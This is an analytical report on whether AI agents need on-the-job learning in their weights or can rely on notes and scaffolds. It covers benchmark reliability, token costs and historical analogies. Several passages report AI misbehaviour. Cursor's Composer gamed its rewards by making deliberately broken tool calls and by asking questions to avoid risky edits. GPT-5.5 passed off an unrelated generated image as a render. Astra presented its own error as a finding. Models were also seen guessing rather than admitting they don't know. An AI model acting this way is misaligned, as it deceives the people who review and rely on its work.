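It makes sense to combine these methods if each fails at something different. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue for doing this deliberately. Frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting and instability, and can leave a network less able to learn. But a system that relies only on its context and stored records has to either let them grow without limit or compress them and risk losing something important. Its fixed model also can't adapt if the work changes fundamentally.

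Their proposal gives the model a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that it can write to immediately. At long intervals, once it has enough experience, the system goes offline, replays its long-term memory and trains the core model on it. The aim is to learn general lessons rather than memorise the records. The museum's rule would stay in the notes, where someone can correct it. The habit of asking every new client about special billing arrangements would go into the weights, because it is useful everywhere and unlikely to go out of date.

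No experiment shows that this plan works, and it leaves out the hard problem of how a system would learn to decide what to consolidate. Current models are bad at this, since they often propose deleting the wrong memories. The division of labour is still convincing. It also means that notes can support learning in the weights as well as compete with it, because a good update is made from good notes.

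Some companies are already working on this. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features Engram, a start-up that Lin co-founded with Dan Biderman to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. The founders want the model to know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, and they imagine everyone having a model that is always training. This is still an ambition, and the test would be the same as at the design firm, comparing Engram's model with an ordinary one that has good notes.

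### Does retraining on users' work count?

One form of learning from use is already part of a commercial product. The makers of the programming tool Cursor retrain Composer, their coding agent, on how people respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours. It gathers billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. The company releases the new version if it passes a set of tests.

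The improvements are small. In a comparison with live users, 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, its feature for suggesting edits. The new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. The developers originally left failed tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to deliberately make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed and corrected both problems. An office that retrained its own agent every night would need someone to watch for similar behaviour, and that person could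 easily mistake an assistant that keeps asking sensible questions for a careful one.

Taken literally, this is learning in the weights, because the model changes after release through use and keeps its earlier abilities. But the updates go into a model that all customers share, not a copy that works for one of them. If the podcast host's fifty pairs of raw and edited transcripts, about 1.2 million tokens, went into a cycle of 2 billion tokens, they would make up 0.06 percent of the data, and another host might want the jokes cut. The shared model would get better at editing for the average host but learn almost nothing about this one.

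A more useful test is whether one customer's corrections make a lasting change to the weights of the model that customer later uses. Shared retraining fails this test, but a version of Composer for a single organisation, which Cursor's developers say they are exploring, could pass it.

The forecast depends a good deal on whether shared retraining counts as the architectural fix or as help for the workarounds. If it counts as the fix, the fix came first, because Cursor was using it while AI was still unreliable at most knowledge work. That would settle the argument but make no practical difference, since the host's assistant would still begin its fifty-first transcript with only its notes. If it counts as help for the workarounds, they become considerably stronger. The developer trains general skill, including skill at reading and writing notes, into a model that everyone uses, and the notes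 hold the local facts. For jobs in which local knowledge is mostly factual, that combination could well become reliable before private learning in the weights is common. It helps much less when the job depends on something like an editor's feel for a particular show.

### Could the fix arrive suddenly?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a reason to expect less warning than usual. An overhang is unused ability that one missing part could release all at once, and here that part is a way to move what a model learns in its context window into its weights. Scaffolds cover this gap well enough to make the models useful. If research like Titans and Hope fills it, and no other obstacle remains, everything built around the gap could improve together. The essay compares this with reinforcement learning, which many people credit with speeding up progress on long tasks. The length of task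 that agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months, and from 2024 it doubled every four to five.

Scaffolds could also hide how close learning in the weights is. A company won't replace good notes with a slightly worse method, however fast that method is improving, so customers may not see it until it works better than the notes.

One reader of the essay suspects that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Designs like Titans use their training text to learn how to learn, but that text is mostly books and documents, which rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and doing better the next time. If that is the bottleneck, today's workarounds may be removing it, because every agent with a log and a supervisor produces such a record. This seems the best reason to take the overhang seriously, though it depends on whether customers let developers train on those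 records.

The public evidence since the essay appeared in January does not look like a sudden release. The sleep experiments in June used models no larger than the Llama model that Google had converted for Hope, though the leading laboratories may publish little of their best work on the subject. The need to test models also slows their release. The essay points out that a model might learn to describe a forbidden request in new terms and then stop refusing it. Composer's developers can test one new version every five hours, but a company with 10,000 private versions would have to test each of them.

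According to the essay, weight updates will probably spread first where a developer can compute them offline and share them among many users. A large employer could be next, with its own copy of a model trained on its code, documents and messages. Even an expensive copy might cost less than a few senior engineers at more than $200,000 a year each. At a bank with thousands of staff, workarounds may therefore have only a few years to prove sufficient before weight updates become available. The design firm and the podcast host, who wouldn't use a private model enough to justify its cost, will probably depend on notes for longer.

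## How reliable AI is at real work, and what it costs

Until a small firm can afford a private model that learns, it has to judge AI agents whose weights stay fixed while they work. Any measure of these agents' performance therefore also shows how well the workarounds perform so far. By late 2026, agents at OpenAI could complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On a test of freelance work, the best agent matched a paid professional on about one project in six. Both figures had at least doubled within a year, but a competent employee would do far better.

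### Right half the time, or four times in five

METR calls the task lengths it measures time horizons. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the time horizons of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success but only about an hour and a half for 80 percent. The first figure could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours, and the second anywhere from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR thought the companies' unreleased models could probably manage 16 hours or more at 50 percent and three to four hours at 80 percent.

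The two horizons are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results that amounts to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. Horizons of 12 hours and an hour and a half imply that b is about two thirds, so a task has to be eight times shorter for success to rise from 50 to 80 percent. If b were 2, the 80 percent horizon would be six hours. The same curve gives a 57 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task, and it doesn't reach 90 percent until tasks are down to 27 minutes.

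Success falls slowly as tasks get longer because length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited attempts, each checked perfectly, would raise its success rate on these tasks only from about half to about two thirds.

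METR finds that the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates. If both double every four to five months, as the 50 percent horizon has since 2024, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length a year or slightly more after the 50 percent horizon does. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. When it enlarged its task collection in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that few of the tasks were still beyond the newest models, and it now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the successful runs illegitimate.

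An agent's time horizon depends on which people it is measured against. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as the agents, from the same instructions, as quickly as they can. They know the field but not the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A 12-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence of how an agent compares with a colleague who has worked there for six months. If that colleague could do the 12-hour task in four hours, the agent's horizon measured against her would be four hours.

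Agents seem to be less reliable at a company's own work than on benchmark tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. METR's curve for public models in the spring would predict about 72 percent for a three-hour task, and OpenAI had better models by October. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. But the kind of task may also explain part of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while OpenAI's depend on a large private codebase and on what its researchers want. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead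 of running automatic tests.

The average also covers very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. People can usually tell from a few numbers that a training run is going wrong. Serving code has to fit a system whose parts depend on each other in ways outsiders can't know, and Steven Byrnes would expect a model with fixed weights to struggle with that kind of system.

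### Work that a client would accept

Most office workers don't write software, and tests of AI on their work give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, it reported that the model matched or beat the human in about 71 percent of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which also measures whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, GPT-5.2 succeeded 2.5 percent of the time.

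The two tests cover different kinds of work. In a GDPval task, the model gets all the material at the start and has to produce one finished document or something similar. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A client might ask for a floor plan, several furniture layouts and a realistic picture of the new bathroom, which must all match each other and the site photographs. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

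Scores on the index have risen fast from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The best score at the index's launch, less than eight months earlier, was 2.5 percent. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center also gave the newer models better scaffolds.

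Those scaffolds resemble the compute-heavy workarounds that Brandon Wilson has in mind. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip where the job needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center found that this improved the results, but 84 percent of Fable 5's projects still fell below the standard, including a ring design that looks good but has prongs a jeweller would fault.

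Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, so a time horizon would mean little here. Models failed at some tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't use the time a job takes a person to judge whether it is safe to hand over.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the project files. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's average matched the human verdicts, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, but the true figure was 6.25 percent, so at most about a third of the projects it passed were good. It ranked the models in nearly the right order. But it couldn't operate the professional software well enough to catch a trick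 like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, which came from an image generator and was unrelated to the crude 3D model submitted with it. An AI judge is least reliable on the tasks that AI workers do worst, because both lack the same skills.

OSWorld tests how well AI can use ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, a skill the judge lacked. Computer science students who didn't know the programs completed about 72 percent of the 369 tasks in the original version. When Wilson cited the test in a December 2025 essay, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 66 percent. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model in September 2026.

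Astra's score matches the human score by coincidence and doesn't show that AI has caught up with people. It comes from OSWorld 2.0, a different set of tasks that take the model about 40 minutes each, and covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection. It also includes credit for unfinished work, so an agent that got seven tenths of the way through every task would score 70 percent without finishing any. It is fairer to compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored modestly lower, at 65.7 percent, and took much longer, at about 75 minutes a task.

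Astra scored lower on OpenAI's other tests of professional work. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1 percent for its predecessor and 31.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. It scored 40.9 percent on OpenAI's own data science tasks.

### One organisation's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

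Work that meets 65 percent of the criteria may be less than 65 percent finished, because the models may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. Someone also has to find out which ones they missed. If a task had ten criteria and the model's chance of meeting each was independent of the others, it would need about a 93 percent chance on each to have even odds of producing work that needed no correction.

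One of Astra's mistakes shows why correcting its work can take an expert. In a small pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up would have been misled, and fixing the error required a new experiment. Fable 5.1's failure was easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The examples in its context window didn't teach it to match the style, although this is the sort of skill they ought to convey.

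In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models had not met the employee standard either. That standard is strict, since colleagues revise each other's drafts all the time. The test also understates progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its average score will stay low even as staff hand more tasks to AI.

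A newer test, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16 percent of the time. An employee who failed on three days in ten would soon lose the job, though few employees get through every day without breaking a rule.

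### Knowing when it doesn't know

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tests new models on his own work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He excludes most actual jobs because using a computer is only one part of them. He also thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

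He seems too generous to at least some models, given how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they answer wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, the figure was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

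Suppose a transcript assistant has to supply 100 names and dates and can get 90 of them right without guessing. It would invent about six of the other ten at Astra's rate and usually none at Argon's, which would leave ten gaps. The host can fill ten gaps in a few minutes but would have to check every answer to find six invented ones. The rate alone doesn't determine the number of errors, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess. An agent at work can often look up a fact, but only if it first detects that the fact is missing.

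Fixed weights don't make frequent guessing unavoidable, since none of these models learns on the job and some of them rarely guess. A firm that cares about reliability may therefore do better with a model that scores lower on tests of ability but leaves a gap where it would otherwise have to guess.

### Slow firms or limited machines?

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37 percent. Meanwhile, near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Either AI isn't good enough to affect profits at most companies, or most companies have been slow to use it well. Dwarkesh Patel favours the first explanation.

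The survey can't settle this. It counts companies with any effect, so the share would stay at 37 percent even if the effect doubled in every one of them. Profits may also stay flat when AI helps, because if competitors save the same amount, they may all have to pass the savings on to customers.

OpenAI and Epoch AI both have expert users who want to automate their work, so slow adoption can't be the problem there. OpenAI's researchers also have almost no reason to economise. AI agents still failed at about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. So Patel is partly right, because a good deal of the shortfall comes from the AI itself.

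The same organisations adopt AI quickly once it is good enough, as Epoch AI did with its charts. This may explain why performance can rise for a year without much effect on profits. A model that goes from meeting 50 percent of the criteria to meeting 65 percent saves its users some time, but they still have to read everything and repair most of it. The savings are much larger once the model does a task well enough that nobody has to check or repair its work.

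Some of the shortfall comes from the scaffold, meaning the tools, context and feedback the model is given, rather than from the model or the customer. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes an experiment with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model. According to PyTorchKR's summary, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), improving the scaffold while keeping the weights frozen raised the model's success on 100 programming problems from 52.5 to 65.5 percent, or about a quarter more problems solved. Zvi Mowshowitz had expected gains like this. A firm that gave up on GLM-5.1 after trying it in the original set-up would have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold.

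This is good evidence for Wilson's view, but programming problems come with tests, so the feedback was unusually reliable. Nobody has shown a gain of that size from scaffolding alone on work that a person has to judge.

### Where the computation goes

Companies charge for their models by the token. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, and customers pay double for answers two and a half times as fast. At Astra's price, reading a full context window of a million tokens costs $10, about as much as ten minutes of a worker's time at $60 an hour.

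Filling a model's context window is increasingly useful. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to find the right one of eight similar items hidden in a text. With texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 percent and its predecessor 73.8 percent. So an agent could load a client's entire correspondence and make good use of it.

But because the software resends the whole history at every step, the agent reads it many times. If each of n steps adds m tokens, the total the model reads is

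m + 2m + … + nm = m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. An agent that prepares a report in 100 steps of 2,000 tokens ends with a history of only 200,000 tokens, but it has read 10.1 million tokens along the way, at a cost of about $101. With 200 steps, it would read 40.2 million tokens for about $402. Twice the work costs nearly four times as much.

Caching makes this much cheaper, because the provider keeps the results of its earlier computation and the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier history. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the report costs about $12. The saving disappears if the scaffold keeps changing the start of the history, for instance by inserting new notes there, because the model must then process everything after the change again. This is one reason published comparisons disagree about which model is cheaper. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists the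 form of the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the share of cached text and the scaffold as causes of large differences in the cost of a task.

Repeated attempts and checks multiply the cost of a single attempt. Four attempts at the report cost $48. If having a model check each version costs half as much as writing it, the checks add $24 and bring the total to $72, six times the cost of one attempt. Reasoning at length before each answer adds to this, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

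### What an accepted report costs

A firm pays for reports it can use, and computation is only part of their cost. Suppose a worker costs the firm $60 an hour and takes three hours to write a report. If an agent writes it, the worker spends half an hour reviewing the result. If the result is unusable, the worker throws it away and writes the report after all. The expected cost is

a + r + (1 − p)w

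where a is the cost of computation, r the cost of the review, w the cost of having the worker write it, and p the chance that the agent's report is usable. Here r is $30 and w is $180. The agent is worth using as long as a + r is less than p × w.

OpenAI's 46 percent is a reasonable guess at p for one attempt at a three-hour task. Nobody knows how much four attempts and a check would raise p for reports, so the table gives two possibilities.

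| Who writes the report | Computation | Review | Rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $0 | $0 | $180 | $180 |
| Agent, one attempt, 46% usable | $12 | $30 | $97 | $139 |
| Agent, four attempts and checks, 60% usable | $72 | $30 | $72 | $174 |
| Agent, four attempts and checks, 80% usable | $72 | $30 | $36 | $138 |
| The same 80%, at a quarter of the token price | $18 | $30 | $36 | $84 |

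A single attempt saves the firm almost a quarter of the cost, even though more than half of the attempts fail. The heavy version costs $60 more in computation, so it has to raise the share of usable reports from 46 to about 79 percent just to save as much as a single attempt. The tests of AI judges suggest that this would be hard, because the check can't always recognise a bad report. For a worker who costs $20 an hour, a single attempt would still save a few dollars, but the heavy version would cost $94 to replace $60 of work, even if 80 percent of its reports were usable.

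If computation cost a quarter as much, the heavy version would clearly be the best choice, but $66 of the remaining $84 would still pay for a person's time. The firm can save that $66 only if it stops reading the reports. If an unnoticed mistake costs the firm $1,000 on average, a $30 review is worth the money whenever more than 3 percent of the reports are wrong. The firm therefore needs 97 percent reliability before it can stop reviewing, and more if mistakes cost more than that. So an improvement from 80 to 97 percent can matter more to an employer than one from 46 to 80, because it can remove the need for review.

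The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of such costs on real projects. Its spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If every project had used up its limit, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, so the most capable model would have been the most expensive per success. The real figures are lower because most projects stayed under the limit. But they leave out the reviewer, who has to inspect about six of Fable 5's deliverables to find an acceptable one. At half an hour each and $60 an hour, that adds $190 per accepted project. The original Remote Labor Index paper values the 240 projects at over $140,000, or roughly $600 each, so a professional was probably still competitive on a randomly chosen project. A sensible client, though, would give the agent only the kinds of project it usually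 gets right.

Some employers already spend far more on computation than a $180 report could justify. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Over 230 working days, that comes to about $550,000 a year, enough to employ five of the $60-an-hour workers full time. At Astra's price, it would buy 240 million tokens of fresh input a day, or 8,000 times what Epoch AI supposes a person reads. OpenAI can justify this because its researchers are very highly paid and a faster discovery may be worth far more than their salaries. But its spending is a poor guide to what a design firm will do, since at most firms $2,400 a day would be more than the pay of the person it was meant to help.

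The attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, is a more extreme case. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation, as much as the report writer's work costs over ten months. That was cheap for a result that specialists had missed and that other cryptographers could check without repeating the search, but a routine report is less valuable and harder to check.

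SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips and models, concludes from this difference that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). It also criticises GDPval for choosing its subjects by their share of the economy. The firm's own test covers fields such as chip design, biology and trading, where it expects the best models to have the most effect. That is sensible for anyone following the most powerful models, but GDPval's broad choice of subjects is better for judging whether AI can do ordinary office work. The firm's point about price suggests that the best model may be too expensive for such work.

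### Cheaper tokens, longer jobs

The *State of AI Report* finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, according to PyTorchKR. At that rate, the cost after a year would be about 8 percent of the original (0.53⁴), and the $72 heavy version of the report would cost less than $6. Stewart notes that Epoch AI has concluded that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. The same newsletter describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

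Both are true because when an hour-long task becomes cheap, people start giving agents tasks that take a day. Suppose task length doubles every four months, so that after a year an agent takes eight times as many steps. If it rereads its whole history at each step, it reads about 64 times as many tokens. Even with prices at 8 percent of their old level, the task costs about five times as much as last year's. If the scaffold uses notes and compaction to keep the history at a fixed length, the agent reads only eight times as many tokens, and the cost falls by more than a third. Because notes save money as well as help the agent remember, companies have a reason to use them even where a longer context window would give slightly better results.

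That calculation understates the cost of the longer tasks, because the price fall of 47 percent a quarter applies to a fixed level of performance. The price of the newest model has fallen far more slowly, and anyone who upgrades at every release pays that price. Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, but he thinks it isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Firms can stay a step behind the best models and wait for prices to fall when the work is routine, but not when only the best models can do it.

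Longer jobs also produce more for someone to check. If reading takes a sixth as long as writing, as it does for the three-hour report, a person needs most of a working day to review what would have taken a week to write. The agent may finish it overnight for a few dollars, but cheaper tokens don't reduce the reviewer's wage.

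## What the history of technology suggests

Brandon Wilson expects that workarounds will make AI good enough to need little review, and that this will happen before learning in the weights is ready. Part of his confidence comes from history. Deep Blue and the aeroplane succeeded without copying human chess players or birds, and he expects a clumsy, expensive solution to arrive first again.

An advocate can always find two good examples, so it is fairer to compare more cases, including failures, by asking the same four questions about each. Was the environment closed, meaning that people knew the rules and possible events in advance? Could they check for errors easily? Did costs fall? Did the clumsy solution achieve the original goal or only part of it?

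### Why brute force worked in chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½. It used a method that the mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. The machine tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to a certain depth, then scores each final position by how good it is for the machine. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring option on its turns and its opponent will choose the lowest.

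The number of positions grows very fast. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking d turns ahead takes about 35^d positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning can reduce this to about 35^(d/2), because one strong reply is enough to rule out a bad move and the machine can skip the rest. Looking 12 turns ahead then takes

35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion

positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so this would take it nine seconds, and it had about three minutes per move. It could use the rest to follow forcing lines, such as series of captures, as far as 40 turns ahead.

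Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the machine can work out exactly what position a series of moves would produce without playing them. Counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning, and nobody disputes the result.

Even so, speed was not enough. Deep Blue had also played Kasparov in 1996 and was level with him after four games, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the team responded by improving the machine's chess knowledge, although the same programming effort could have made it two to four times faster. The team also made it possible to adjust how much each feature counted when the machine scored a position, and changed these weights between games in the 1997 match.

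Deep Blue therefore supports Wilson's argument less than it first appears to. The machine was poor at learning from one game to the next, so people adjusted its weights for it. An office agent with the same support would need an engineer to review its work every evening and correct the agent before morning. A podcast host could not afford that, though IBM could for a match against the world champion.

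Costs soon fell. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary processor beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. It examined 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue.

The elegant solution came 20 years after Deep Blue. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For any position, its network produces v, a prediction of the result, and p, a probability for each move. A search then concentrates on the moves that look promising. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training adjusts the network to reduce

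(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the actual result of the game and π is the share of the search that each move received. The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second makes it better at picking out immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search is then better too.

After four hours of this, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program that relied on hand-written rules and fast search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 games and lost 6 in a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero still dominated with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish pulled ahead only when it had 30 times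 as much time as AlphaZero.

AlphaZero used a lot of computation, with its self-play running on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It moved much of the computation from the game to the training beforehand. Learning in the weights would do the same for an office agent, which would learn a client's rules once instead of rereading them every morning. But AlphaZero had finished training before it played these matches. It is an example of very good training before release, so it doesn't show that a system has to learn on the job.

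What happened in chess did not carry over to the board game Go, although Go is just as closed and a program can determine the winner just as easily. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that nobody managed to write good rules for judging a Go position, so programs had to learn how. Go also has about 250 legal moves per turn. Looking 12 turns ahead would mean examining about 130,000 times as many positions as in chess, so a search that took Deep Blue nine seconds would take two weeks. No program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap until programs used neural networks, so in Go the learned solution came first.

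### What aeroplanes do and don't prove

Aeroplanes fly without flapping, so a machine can do an animal's job in a different way. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the AI industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is trying to turn the Wright brothers' invention into a Boeing 737 as fast as it can. His comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI must learn on the job simply because people do, but a weaker one to Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI can't get the same results without learning.

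The comparison with flight doesn't help with timing, because nobody had a practical mechanical bird to compare with the aeroplane. The Wrights' approach was also the less expensive one. They had spent about $1,000, while their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine about four times as powerful as theirs. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

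The Wrights checked their ideas cheaply by testing wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and practising on gliders before they added an engine. They got the idea of twisting the wings for balance from birds. Wind meant that their environment was not fully closed, but costs later fell and the goal was reached. The first 737 flew in 1967, more than 60 years after the Wrights' first powered flight, which is presumably longer than Lambert has in mind.

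### Two costly methods that came first

Wilson could have chosen better examples from heavy industry. To make a bomb, the Manhattan Project needed uranium rich in the isotope U-235, which makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium. Isotopes of uranium are almost identical chemically, so engineers pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing U-235 are slightly lighter and get through slightly more often. The best possible gain at each barrier is

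√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

where the two numbers are the weights of the molecules. To reach 90 percent U-235, the ratio of U-235 to the rest has to rise about 1,240 times, which takes about 1,700 barriers in a row even in theory.

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had nearly 3,000 stages and cost about $500 million. During the war it did only part of the uranium enrichment, and an even more wasteful electromagnetic method did the rest. Soon afterwards diffusion could do all the enrichment. The Manhattan Project had also tried centrifuges but abandoned them. Soviet engineers were running them on an industrial scale by the early 1960s, and modern ones use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does. The last American diffusion plant nevertheless ran until 2013.

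Gaseous diffusion resembles repeated checking. Small gains multiply over many stages, as small errors do in a long task, and gas that doesn't get through a barrier returns to an earlier stage to be processed again. But every barrier favours the right molecules, if only slightly, and instruments can measure the result. Repeated checks by a language model would achieve nothing if each one passed wrong answers as often as right ones.

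The Birkeland-Eyde process made fertiliser out of air. From 1905, factories in Norway blew air through an electric arc so hot that some of the nitrogen and oxygen combined. Making a tonne of nitric acid this way took about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, more than an average American home now uses in a year. This was economical near Norwegian waterfalls, where power was very cheap, but almost nowhere else. In 1913 the German company BASF opened the first factory to use the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. It spread around the world, and the Norwegians began switching to it in the late 1920s.

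The arc process came first by eight years and made good fertiliser, but it never supplied much of the world's nitrogen because it needed so much electricity that its costs couldn't fall far. Token prices have fallen much faster, which is in Wilson's favour. If they stopped falling, heavy scaffolds might end up in a similar position, worth paying for at a company like OpenAI but not at a design firm.

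### Successes that stayed narrow

Expert systems were the office AI of the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote what they knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, so the main expense was human labour rather than computation. One such system, XCON, succeeded at working out the parts needed for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with at least 95 percent accuracy. It had a catalogue to work from, and staff found mistakes when they assembled the machine.

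The catalogue kept changing, though. XCON grew to more than 6,000 rules, and Digital expected to change about half of them every year. Many other companies found that this upkeep cost more than their expert systems saved, and the market for them collapsed in the late 1980s. Notes in plain language are much easier to write than XCON's rules, but someone or something still has to keep them accurate.

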